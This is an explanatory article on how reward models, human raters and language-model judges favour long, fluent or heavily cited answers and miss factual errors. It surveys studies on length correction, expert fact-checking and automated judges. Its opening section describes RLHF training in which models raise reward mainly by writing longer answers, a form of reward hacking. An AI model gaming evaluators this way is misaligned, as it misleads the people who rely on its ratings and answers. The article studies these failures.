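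Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length, with each group spanning 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and compared the reward model's scores before and after training within each group. Any increase within a group has to come from something other than length.

They also replaced the reward model with a simple formula that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

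Here are the results. The win rates are against the same model before this training, with language models standing in for human judges.

| Preferences | Average length before and after training | Share of the higher score not due to length | Win rate, normal training | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
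| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

With the WebGPT preferences, almost all of the gain in score came from longer answers. Length explained less of the gain with the Stack Exchange preferences, but those answers were already close to the maximum length before training and had little room to grow.

The length-only reward did about as well as the normal one on all three sets. Judges' preference for long answers explains only part of this result. Singhal and colleagues also had the untrained WebGPT model write eight answers and picked the longest. These averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training towards a target length must have changed something else that the judges liked, perhaps making the answers more descriptive.

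In the WebGPT data, the original raters chose the longer answer only 56% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. Length was an easy pattern to learn, and the reward model relied on it far more than the raters had. These experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and larger reward models may learn more from the same preferences.

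### Citations that don't support the claim

More recently, *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that search the web. The researchers ran a website where users asked a question, received answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. They collected about 12,000 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025.

The researchers then estimated how each feature of an answer affected the vote, using the same kind of formula that reward models use. Each coefficient shows how the odds of winning change when an answer has more of a feature than its rival. The last column converts the coefficient into the expected share of wins for an answer that has one unit more of the feature, on the study's standardised scale, than an otherwise equal rival.

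| Feature | Coefficient | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all questions | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, simple factual questions | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims with a citation that supports them | 0.29 | 57% |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.27 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations raised an answer's rating almost as much as supporting ones. Some linked to pages on a related topic, and others to pages that said something slightly different from the claim. A user who doesn't open the links can't tell the irrelevant citations from the supporting ones.

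Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. This doesn't prove that users ignore contradictions, because Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check citations in only about 800 conversations. If contradictions are rare, a sample that small can't measure their effect well.

Some of the study's results don't fit a simple preference for more of everything. Models that reasoned before answering tended to win more often, although they cited fewer sources than similar models that didn't reason first. Answers that cited Wikipedia were slightly less likely to win, possibly because its articles are broad and often not recent enough for questions about current events. Miroyan and colleagues stress that all of these are correlations. An answer with more citations may also be better researched, and users may have voted for it for that reason.

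### How to correct a score for length

To test for a length effect, an evaluator can add the difference in length to the model of pairwise choices:

probability that A beats B = logistic(s_A − s_B + γz)

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two language models, and logistic(x) means 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The coefficient γ measures the effect of length. If it is clearly above zero, voters tend to choose the longer answer even after the formula adjusts for which model wrote it. Dividing by the total length makes 20 and 40 words count as very different, but 500 and 520 as nearly the same.

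Suppose users compare models X and Y on 200 questions:

| Lengths | z | Comparisons | Wins for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X writes 300 words, Y writes 100 | 0.5 | 160 | 112 (70%) |
| Both write 150 words | 0 | 40 | 18 (45%) |

X wins 130 of the 200 comparisons, or 65%. When the lengths are equal, the formula reduces to logistic(s_X − s_Y), so a 45% win rate means that s_X − s_Y is ln(0.45/0.55), or −0.20. When X writes three times as much, its 70% win rate means that the whole sum is ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. The length term is therefore 0.85 − (−0.20), or 1.05, and since z is 0.5, γ is 2.1.

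To correct the score, the evaluator sets z to zero. X's win rate then falls from 65% to 45%, so the other model now ranks higher. In real data, lengths vary from one pair to the next, and a program finds the values that best fit all the votes.

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied this method to a website where people vote on answers from unnamed chatbots. They also added terms for headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

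Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, use a similar formula for a test in which a language model compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed rival, the baseline:

probability of beating the baseline = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d/σ) + ψ × g)

θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length and σ is the typical size of that difference. The function tanh levels off, so the first few hundred additional words matter more than the next few hundred. The last term allows for the fact that some requests (g is their difficulty) suit one model better than another. The corrected score again leaves out the length term.

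One test compared GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers with those it gave when asked for as much detail as possible or asked to be concise. The detailed answers won 64.3% of comparisons with the normal ones, and the concise answers won 22.9%. After the correction for length, these figures were 51.6% and 41.9%. The advantage of the detailed answers almost disappeared, but the concise ones still lost more often than not. They may have left out something useful, or the correction may not have captured the whole effect of length.

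The correction also brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues treat the Arena's human votes as the standard to approximate, but Li and colleagues show that those votes also favour long answers. A closer match therefore doesn't prove that the correction removed the preference for length.

Neither formula works well if a model always writes much more than its rival. Suppose X had written 300 words and Y 100 in all 200 comparisons, and X had won 70%. X could be the better model and length might not matter, or the two could be equally good and length might matter a lot. The votes would fit both explanations equally well. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this problem, and suggests prompting models to write some shorter or longer answers when it occurs.

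### Why a corrected score can still reward errors

A length correction removes the advantage that an answer gets from being longer. It does nothing about errors that nobody noticed.

Suppose two models each write 120 words about Lise Meitner. One says that she fled in July 1936 and that Otto Robert Frisch was her cousin. The other says that she fled in the late 1930s and that Frisch was a relative. Both details in the first answer are wrong, while the second answer is vaguer but true. Because the answers are the same length, z is zero. If voters don't notice the errors and 60% of them prefer the more specific answer, the formula attributes the whole advantage to the model's strength. A model that often invents precise details could then get a high score that is supposedly corrected for style.

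Adding more style terms has the same limitation. Arena, as the voting website is now called, later added a control for how positive an answer sounds, and it describes that analysis as observational too. None of these terms measures whether the claims are true.

To include that information, somebody has to check the claims and count the errors in each answer. The formula can then have another term:

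probability that A beats B = logistic(s_A − s_B + γz − δ × (errors in A − errors in B))

If δ is close to zero, errors barely reduce an answer's votes. Search Arena's analysis of contradicting citations is a rough version of this test. But δ only measures how voters treat errors, so it will be small if voters overlook them. In that case, an evaluator who wants errors to count will have to choose a larger penalty or report the error rate separately.

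The correction can also remove credit that an answer deserves. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is longer and may also be better. If good answers tend to be long, γ includes some of the value of their content, and the corrected score penalises models that explain more.

### Detail that the reader wants

Someone who asks for an overview of a disease usually wants more than one sentence, and can reasonably prefer the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a legitimate goal because longer answers can be more informative. Dubois and colleagues describe equal length as a simplifying assumption of their method, and nobody has shown that readers want every model to write the same amount.

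Some evidence suggests that people's preference for longer answers depends on more than word count. In Search Arena, length had less than half as much effect for simple factual questions as for questions overall. Hosking and colleagues' raters preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem. Only the user knows how much they wanted to read, so an outside judge who calls the preference a bias may be wrong about what the user needed.

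But this argument only justifies a preference for accurate detail. A user who wants the date of Meitner's flight gains nothing from a wrong one. In Wu and Aji's study, crowdworkers chose the longer of two correct answers 67% of the time, 17 points more than an even split. When the longer answer contained major errors, they still chose it over the short correct one 58% of the time. About half of the advantage remained, even though much of the added content was false.

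### Designs that separate the two

The most direct way to separate deserved from undeserved preference is to start with one short, correct answer and make three longer versions of it, all of the same length. The first adds filler, such as repetition and general remarks. The second adds true and relevant details, and the third adds the same details with the facts changed. Raters then compare each longer version with the short one. Here are some invented results:

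| Longer version | Chosen over the short answer |
|---|---|
| Filler | 55% |
| True details | 70% |
| False details | 66% |

In this example, extra words alone add five percentage points. True details add another 15 and false details another 11, so only four points depend on whether the added facts are correct. Raters who checked every fact should choose the version with false details much less than half the time. Wu and Aji's experiment resembles this design, but GPT-4 wrote each of their answers separately, so the answers could also differ in other ways.

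To test the effect of tone, researchers can keep an answer's claims the same, change only how confidently it states them, and assign the versions to raters at random. Steyvers and colleagues did this for single answers to exam and trivia questions. For a long answer, researchers would also need to check that the cautious version still makes every claim, since a model told to sound unsure may leave some out.

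These designs show how raters treat answers prepared by researchers, but users may treat answers to their own questions differently. Li and colleagues propose randomised trials to study this. For example, a voting website could have the same model answer a user's question twice, once in about 100 words and once in about 300, and ask which answer the user prefers. Someone would then check the claims in both. If users chose the longer answer just as often when its extra claims were false as when they were true, the votes would show that users like detail, but not that the detail had helped them.

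## Why knowledgeable and careful readers still miss errors

Many of the people who overlooked errors in those experiments were crowdworkers with a few minutes for each answer, or participants who knew little about the subject. Qualifications do seem to help, since annotators with a master's degree in Wu and Aji's experiment penalised major errors far more than crowdworkers did. But specialists who check text in their own field, with time and a financial reason to be careful, also miss a large share of the errors.

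### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

Huang and colleagues needed to know how far they could trust the experts who labelled DeepFact-Bench, their 2026 test for claim checkers. They recruited doctoral students in fields such as control theory, public health and education, each the first author of at least one peer-reviewed paper in the area. They preferred students to professors because more senior researchers in a pilot were often less familiar with the fine details of recent work.

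Each specialist wrote six research questions on topics they knew well. Three AI research systems answered the questions with long reports, and the specialist picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking. They then judged about 40 sentences from each report without an AI checker. Huang and colleagues had selected sentences that were important to the report or likely to be wrong. The specialists could save their work and return to it later. They earned about $30 an hour on average and knew they had to pass hidden tests to get their full pay.

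The hidden tests were 143 sentences for which Huang and colleagues already knew the right verdict. They had planted errors in 120 of them, and the other 23 were supported. The specialists judged 60.8% correctly, which is 87 sentences. Some simple rules give a sense of what that means:

| How to judge the 143 sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Accept every sentence | 16% |
| Toss a coin | 50% |
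| The specialists' verdicts | 60.8% |
| Mark every sentence "unsupported" | 84% |

The specialists didn't know that most of the hidden sentences were false, so it would be unfair to blame them for doing worse than the last rule. But the comparison does show that 60.8% is not the share of errors they caught. If they got all 23 supported sentences right, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, or 53%. If they got all 23 wrong, they caught 87, or 73%, but that is hardly plausible for people who know the field. If they accepted 18 of the 23, for example, they caught 69 errors, or 58%. They missed at least a quarter of the planted errors and perhaps nearly half.

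They also reported high confidence in their verdicts, so asking which ones they were sure of would probably not have exposed most of the mistakes.

### What the planted errors looked like

Huang and colleagues collected mistakes that AI research systems had made on their own and sorted them by the stage of research at which they arise. They then altered sentences from the reports to create similar mistakes. Confirming that an alteration made a sentence wrong is much easier than checking a report from scratch.

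One altered sentence came from a report on antibiotic resistance genes in soil bacteria. The original credited one paper with a finding about how these genes spread and another with a finding about how long they persist. The altered version swapped the two papers. Both papers are real and on the topic, and both findings are unchanged, so a specialist could recognise everything in the sentence and still miss the error.

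A second alteration changed the estimated share of bacterial cells that carry a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. A third came from a report on language learning. The original described persistence as one of several factors associated with better listening scores, alongside motivation and age. In the altered version, persistence was the main factor and the others had little influence.

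Faulty test sentences are unlikely to explain the low score. When Huang and colleagues later showed the specialists the hidden sentences and explained how they had been made, the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts. The specialists could also recognise many of the errors when shown evidence, since their accuracy rose to 90.9% over later rounds in which they reviewed verdicts from AI checkers.

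However, the 143 sentences came from 15 reports, which at three reports each implies only five specialists. One weak or tired person could have lowered the average noticeably, and five doctoral students cannot represent experts in general. The instructions were also strict, because a sentence counted as unsupported if any part of it was. A specialist who confirmed the main finding but didn't check which paper it came from would have missed the swapped papers, an error many readers would consider minor.

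In the pilot, annotators who specialised in one branch of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes when they checked a report on a neighbouring branch, which suggests how narrow expertise can be. They also concentrated well on the first several claims but did worse as long sessions went on, although Huang and colleagues give no figures for this decline.

### Journal reviewers who knew their subject

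Medical journals have run similar tests on their reviewers. In 1998 Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn published a trial that used a paper already accepted by the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They inserted eight weaknesses in its design, analysis and interpretation and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a review mentioned two of the eight on average, and 16% mentioned none.

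Ten years later, Sara Schroter and colleagues published a larger test, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* About 600 *BMJ* reviewers received up to three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors.

| Test | Major errors planted | Average number found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee, Gale and Martyn | 8 | 2.0 | 25% |
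| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.6 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.7 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

Some reviewers in the later study attended a workshop or worked through a training package after the first paper, but the training made little difference.

These rates are lower than the 53% to 73% in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks differed, so the gap doesn't show that the reviewers were less able. The doctoral students had to judge every selected sentence, whereas reviewers choose what to write in their reports, and an error counts as found only if the report mentions it. A reviewer who notices a fatal flaw in how the researchers assigned patients to treatments may not list a smaller one. Most of the errors in the reviewed papers were also weaknesses of method, which take a different kind of judgement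 to spot than a wrong date does. In both kinds of study, qualified people read a text in their own area, usually alone, and missed many errors that someone had planted.

Giving an AI answer an overall rating is more like the reviewer's task than the doctoral students', because the rater gets the whole text and has to decide which parts deserve attention.

### Fluent answers and informed readers

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested whether good writing can make up for false content. Users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a web page that summarises the university's research. The participants had first passed a quiz on the subject, so they knew something about it, but they may not have known the particular facts that the chatbot got wrong.

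Readers may have rated the answers equally because they missed the false statements, or they may have noticed some and still liked the answer because it was pleasant to read. The result is therefore strong evidence that informed readers can give equal ratings to answers that differ in accuracy, but weaker evidence about how many errors those readers noticed.

A conversational manner can have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State. People trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar explain that people commonly assume machines lack human intuition and judgement, and that a chatty manner weakens this assumption and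 makes them less wary. Tools for verifying the information made users more sceptical, but a reader can trust an answer less without knowing which sentence is wrong.

People who evaluate answers with a detailed scoring form can also be swayed by the quality of the writing. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people assess answers from several anonymised chatbots in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues such as fluency and structure, and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible. They also confused criteria on the form, such as correctness and relevance. This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters marked irrelevant answers as factually wrong more often.

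The three rounds don't isolate the effect of dense tasks, because Oliveira and colleagues deliberately changed the scoring form along with the tasks. The evaluators may have used more shortcuts because the material was harder, because the new form encouraged them, or because they were tired of the work by the third round.

### Errors that need no outside source

If readers missed errors only because facts take work to look up, they would do well when everything they need is on the page. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Its 24 participants worked in fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare, and most regularly did analytical work. Each was paid $70 an hour to judge 15 answers to questions from a standard test of critical thinking.

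One question stated that freedom of speech is important in modern society and that a country which dictates opinions cannot be called a democracy. It then asked whether this statement assumes that free speech has not always been important to democracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 explained that the statement is about the present and doesn't depend on history, and concluded "No". For seven of the 15 questions, Friedman and colleagues planted an error by changing only the conclusion. A wrong version of this example would keep the same analysis but end with "Yes", and a reader could catch the error by comparing the last line with the analysis above it.

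The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words. Afterwards, the researchers divided them into three groups by length and used a statistical model to estimate how often people judged them correctly:

| Length | Wrong answers caught | 95% interval | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% | 72% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% | 81% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% | 80% |

Averaged over the three lengths, participants accepted about 77% of the right answers and 64% of the wrong ones, so correctness made only a modest difference. Some did spot the problem, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end".

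Friedman and colleagues suggest that errors may be easiest to find in answers of medium length, but they have too little data to establish this. Their intervals are wide and overlap. Each of the three length groups has only two or three wrong answers, so one unusually easy question could produce much of the peak at medium length. The researchers adjusted for differences in difficulty between questions, but no statistical adjustment is reliable with so few questions. They also didn't assign the lengths in advance or measure how long people spent reading.

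The results also don't apply directly to long answers. The longest text in the experiment had 150 words, and each wrong answer had one error of reasoning in a fixed place, whereas a 600-word biography may have several factual errors anywhere in it. The experiment does show, more narrowly, that people with analytical experience missed most of the errors even when the task required no outside sources or specialist knowledge, so better access to evidence would not have been enough.

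### Too little time to check every claim

Readers often miss factual errors because they don't have time to check every claim. Huang and colleagues' annotators spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, including later review rounds. In the main part of the test, the first round took 65.5% of the specialists' time. If the share was similar for all 944 claims, a first check took about 17 minutes. An answer with 50 such claims would then take about 14 hours to check, or 21 hours with the later rounds, which is far longer than anyone spends rating a chatbot answer.

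Some of these claims are slow to check even for someone who knows where to look. One report cited a paper for the claim that researchers had trained special reward models to evaluate long texts. The paper does describe an earlier work that way, but the earlier work used existing language models as judges, without training a new one. A reader who checked only the cited paper would have accepted the claim.

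Facts in a biography are quicker to check, but the time still adds up. Suppose a rater can look up a share c of the claims, a lookup exposes an error with probability h, and the rater notices an error without looking it up with probability k. The expected detection rate is then

detection rate = c × h + (1 − c) × k

Suppose an answer has 50 claims, each lookup takes two minutes and the rater has ten minutes. The rater can then look up 10% of the claims. If looking up a false claim reveals the error 90% of the time, and the rater recognizes 20% of the errors in the remaining claims from their own knowledge, they find 27% of all the errors. Doubling the time to 20 minutes raises this only to 34%, because the rater must still rely on their own knowledge for four fifths of the claims. Looking up every claim would take an hour and 40 minutes and find 90%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate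 how a conscientious rater with a search engine can still miss most errors. A rater can do better by guessing well which claims are likely to be wrong.

Paid raters often have less than ten minutes per task. In July 2023 Davey Alba reported in *Bloomberg* on contractors who rated answers for Google's chatbot Bard. Internal documents set deadlines as short as three minutes for some tasks, and the instructions for judging helpfulness said raters didn't need to do a rigorous fact check. In September 2025 Varsha Bansal reported in the *Guardian* on people who rated answers from Google's later models, including a technical writer who had to finish dozens of tasks a day in about ten minutes each. These accounts concern contractors for one company and don't show what is typical. But time was also short in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, where the pay implied less than three minutes for a pair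 of answers. If the two answers had 50 claims between them, that would leave under four seconds per claim, including reading time.

A rater who checks thoroughly under these conditions either earns less or misses the deadline. Raters who check less are doing the job in the time they were paid for, so it would be wrong to call them lazy. More time would not fully solve the problem, because Huang and colleagues' specialists averaged many minutes per claim and still accepted planted errors.

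### Errors that occur only rarely

People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it rarely appears. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), where participants looked for tools in cluttered pictures similar to X-rays of luggage. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely found a tool gave up sooner on each picture, although the tools were no harder to see.

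Raters of AI answers may be in a similar position. In OpenAI's tests on ordinary conversations, around 1% of claims were wrong, so a person who looks up 30 claims will usually find them all correct and may reasonably conclude that the next 30 aren't worth checking. However, the evidence for this effect comes from people scanning images, and it could be smaller or larger when people look up facts from a text. Researchers could test this by giving raters the same kind of answers with 1%, 10% and 50% of the claims altered.

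Specialists missed many errors in the two experiments that planted errors in AI text, and rarity cannot explain the misses because errors were common in both. Seven of Friedman and colleagues' 15 answers were wrong. Huang and colleagues' test had 621 sentences, of which roughly 41% were unsupported: 120 contained planted errors, and the AI systems had got about 135 others wrong by themselves.

If the effect carries over to text, these experiments overestimate the share of errors that readers catch in everyday use. Raters who catch 60% of planted errors in a test where almost half of the claims are wrong might catch a much smaller share in answers where one claim in 100 is wrong. Anyone who tests raters with planted errors should keep the errors about as rare as they are in real answers, or at least not assume that the measured rate will hold for real answers.

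### Stopping after the first error

A reader who has found one error may miss the next. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search". In a 1990 study with that phrase in its title, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added artificial nodules (small round spots that can indicate a tumour) to chest X-rays that already showed other abnormalities. Radiologists then became worse at detecting the original abnormalities. Despite the name, Berbaum's group later found that radiologists often kept searching after the first find, which may have drawn their attention away from the rest.

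Stopping early can even be sensible for someone who gives overall ratings. If a rater must choose between two biographies and one gets the subject's birthplace wrong, that error may settle the choice. Ben, the imaginary rater who knew that Otto Robert Frisch was Lise Meitner's nephew, could take off a point for "cousin" and move on without checking when she fled Germany. His rating would be defensible, but anyone who used his comments to correct the answer would leave in the wrong date, July 1936.

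The journal reviews are harder to interpret. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper spotted more errors in general than those who did not. Over 60% of them spotted the biased assignment of patients to groups, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. We might expect the opposite if many reviewers stopped at the first serious flaw, but the result doesn't rule out early stopping. Reviewers who read more carefully will both find more errors and reject more papers, and they may still have stopped before listing every error.

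Participants in these AI experiments could not save effort by stopping early, because Huang and colleagues required a separate verdict on each selected sentence, and each of Friedman and colleagues' wrong answers had only one error. Early stopping is a plausible cause of misses in overall ratings, but the evidence for it comes from research on X-rays.

### Wrong details that fit the sentence

People can miss an error even when they know the right answer. In *From words to meaning* (1981), Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people questions such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's and had been warned that some questions would contain a mistake. Psychologists now call this the Moses illusion. It depends on how well the wrong word fits. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure associated with water and a message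 from God, and hardly anyone is fooled when the question names Nixon instead.

The usual explanation is that readers check whether a sentence roughly matches something they know, rather than comparing every word with what they remember. This is fast and nearly always sufficient. It catches errors that don't resemble what the reader remembers, but "worked out the physics with her cousin, Otto Robert Frisch" passes for a person who remembers that Meitner worked with a younger relative, even though Frisch was her nephew.

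Language models are likely to produce plausible errors because they have learned which words tend to occur together. A model that gets a scientist's collaborator wrong will usually name another scientist from the same period, and a wrong year will usually be close to the right one. The errors are therefore often the ones readers are worst at noticing.

Expertise reduces the illusion but doesn't remove it. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (2017), Allison Cantor and Elizabeth Marsh gave graduate students in history and biology questions with false details from both subjects. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners searched for oil, although they went to California for gold. The students were better at noticing such errors in their own subject, but they still missed some, even when the researchers printed the wrong word in bold and underlined it. So the students very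 probably read the word but failed to use what they knew about it.

Some direct evidence also comes from AI answers. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people to judge genuine answers, answers with a minor hallucination and answers with a major one. On average, participants rated the genuine answers as the most truthful, those with minor hallucinations next, and those with major ones last. Readers who noticed every error should also rank the answers this way, so the result doesn't prove that participants overlooked the minor errors.

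The errors that Huang and colleagues planted look like textbook cases of the illusion. The swapped papers were both about resistance genes, and "one in 300" is the kind of number that a specialist might expect in that sentence. But specialists may instead have missed these errors because they never knew which paper made which finding and thought the claim too familiar to be worth looking up. To separate the two causes, researchers could ask the specialists afterwards, without showing them the sentence, which paper had found what. Those who knew the answer but had accepted the sentence missed the error in the same way as people who know that Noah built the ark but still answer a question about how many animals Moses took on it. The others would have needed to open the papers to catch the error.

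## What automated judges miss when they read the whole answer

Checking every claim in a long answer can take a person many hours, so companies and researchers often ask a language model to rate the answer instead. The model usually receives the question, the answer and some instructions, and returns an overall rating or a list of faults. This kind of judge doesn't look anything up, unlike the verifiers that search for evidence claim by claim.

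A judge can miss an error because it lacks the evidence or because it overlooks the error despite having the evidence. If its training data included the year Meitner fled, it can reject "July 1936" in her biography, but it may still miss the mistake. If the biography is about an obscure chemist, the training data may not have included the right year, and careful reading won't reveal that a plausible one is wrong. Giving the judge a source would fix the lack of evidence, but the judge might still overlook the error.

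### Judging without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave the same judges the same texts with and without the source material. In one example, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. A judge that received only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

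The main comparison used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

A more expensive judge did not close this gap. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without the document the three judges' scores differed by only 0.022. Giving the cheapest judge the document would be much better value than using the most expensive one without it.

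A judge without evidence doesn't always err by approving too much. On a set of news summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged most of the wrong sentences but also most of the correct ones:

| What the judge received besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| A correct summary by a person | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
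| The news article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and the correct summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the correct summary made it worse, even when it also had the article. Two good summaries of the same article can include different facts, and the judge seems to have treated facts missing from the reference summary as errors. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer. The problem matters for long answers because many evaluators give the judge a reference answer instead of the sources behind it, and a good biography can contain many facts that another good one leaves out.

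The judge may not need much of the source. In another test, it received only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source text. It found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source and raised slightly more false alarms.

These findings call for caution, partly because Kumar and colleagues work at Hosho, a company in this business, and may have a commercial interest in how people set up judges. Most of the quantitative predictions they derived from a general theory of control systems also failed. Of the 81 specific predictions they tested, 32 met the thresholds they had set in advance. The comparison on the 1,100 claims doesn't depend on that theory, since it uses existing human labels. But those labels record whether a particular document supports a claim, which a judge can hardly know without the document. The gap would probably be smaller for well-known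 facts such as Meitner's place of birth.

### Overlooking an error

In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could recognise errors in 1,001 science answers from Reddit. People wrote the original answers, and a language model then reversed a statement or swapped a term in each one, for example "your RNA" for "your DNA". Human annotators kept only the altered answers that were plausible but wrong.

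GPT-4o was right 67% of the time when it judged one answer at a time, but only 60% of the time when it saw the true and altered versions together and had to choose between them. Guessing would give 50% in that comparison. Six of the nine models were less accurate in the comparison, even though a judge that sees both versions can tell exactly where they differ. One Gemma model improved from 65% to 71%.

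The models also had to mark the altered part of an answer. GPT-4o located 66% of the reversed statements but only 47% of the swapped terms. Across all the models, 61% of the wrong marks for swapped terms fell on text unrelated to the error, such as a prominent technical term elsewhere in the answer. A judge can therefore reject an incorrect answer for the wrong reason, and an editor who follows its comments might change a true statement and leave the error.

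The models in *ReFACT* had no source to consult, so some of these failures come from missing knowledge. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues removed that explanation in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) by giving four models both a text and its summary. The models had to list every statement in the summary that the text didn't support. The test, FINAL, has about 1,400 summaries, and the researchers annotated the errors themselves.

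The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real. On average, the four models found 57% when they read the whole summary carefully, even though they had the text needed to find the rest.

Many of the missed "errors" were true, however. Suppose a text says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary adds that the asteroid was Ryugu. The name is correct but unsupported by the text, and models often don't flag such details. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, such as the name of another asteroid, the judge caught 88% of them. The result on FINAL therefore makes judges look worse at finding false statements than they are, but it still matters for checking whether an answer is faithful to its sources.

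The wording of the task also mattered. When the models first had to say whether the summary contained any error, and listed errors only after a "yes", the share of errors they found fell from 57% to 42%, but a larger share of their complaints were correct. Asking for a list straight away is therefore better for finding as many errors as possible.

### Whole-text reading against decomposition

Peisakhovsky and colleagues also compared whole-text reading with FActScore-style decomposition, giving both methods the source text. Whole-text reading with step-by-step reasoning had an average F1 of 0.60, and decomposition had 0.55.

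Most of that difference came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell from 0.57 to 0.42 with decomposition. For GPT-4o and Llama, the two methods scored within 0.01 of each other. The summaries were also short, typically about a sentence in the published examples, and a judge is less likely to skip a claim in one sentence than in six paragraphs.

In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on longer texts. They took 100 answers of up to 700 characters and had a language model add errors in four steps, making each version less accurate than the last. In an answer about American independence, the model first changed the day of the Declaration, then the year, and finally added the claim that the colonies had been under Spanish rule.

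Every judge received the correct answer for comparison. A good score should fall steadily with each step that adds errors, giving a correlation of −1 between the score and the number of steps. When a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rated whole answers, the correlation was −0.74. When the same model split the answers into claims and a small second model compared those claims with the correct answer, the correlation was −0.83.

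The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Peisakhovsky and colleagues counted the errors a judge could name, while Gharsallah and colleagues measured whether a score reflected the amount of damage. A method that counts claims has an advantage in the second test because each additional error lowers its score by a similar amount. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and a current model may read a whole answer much more thoroughly.

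### Does it matter where the error is?

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) offers some evidence on the position of errors. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Tu and colleagues gave this reasoning to judges that had to decide whether the final answer was correct. They added four irrelevant statements, such as "The Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days", at the beginning or end of the reasoning. They then made one or all of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100.

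| Inserted statements | Answers GPT-4o accepted, inserted at the beginning | Answers GPT-4o accepted, inserted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Four true | 18.4% | 39.2% |
| One false, three true | 13.4% | 35.8% |
| Four false | 23.4% | 36.2% |

Statements inserted early in an answer lowered acceptance much more than those inserted late. The number of false statements had no consistent effect, and GPT-4o accepted more answers with four false statements at the beginning than with one. Most of the drop also occurred when the inserted statements were true, so the judge reacted mainly to the interruption and only slightly to the errors.

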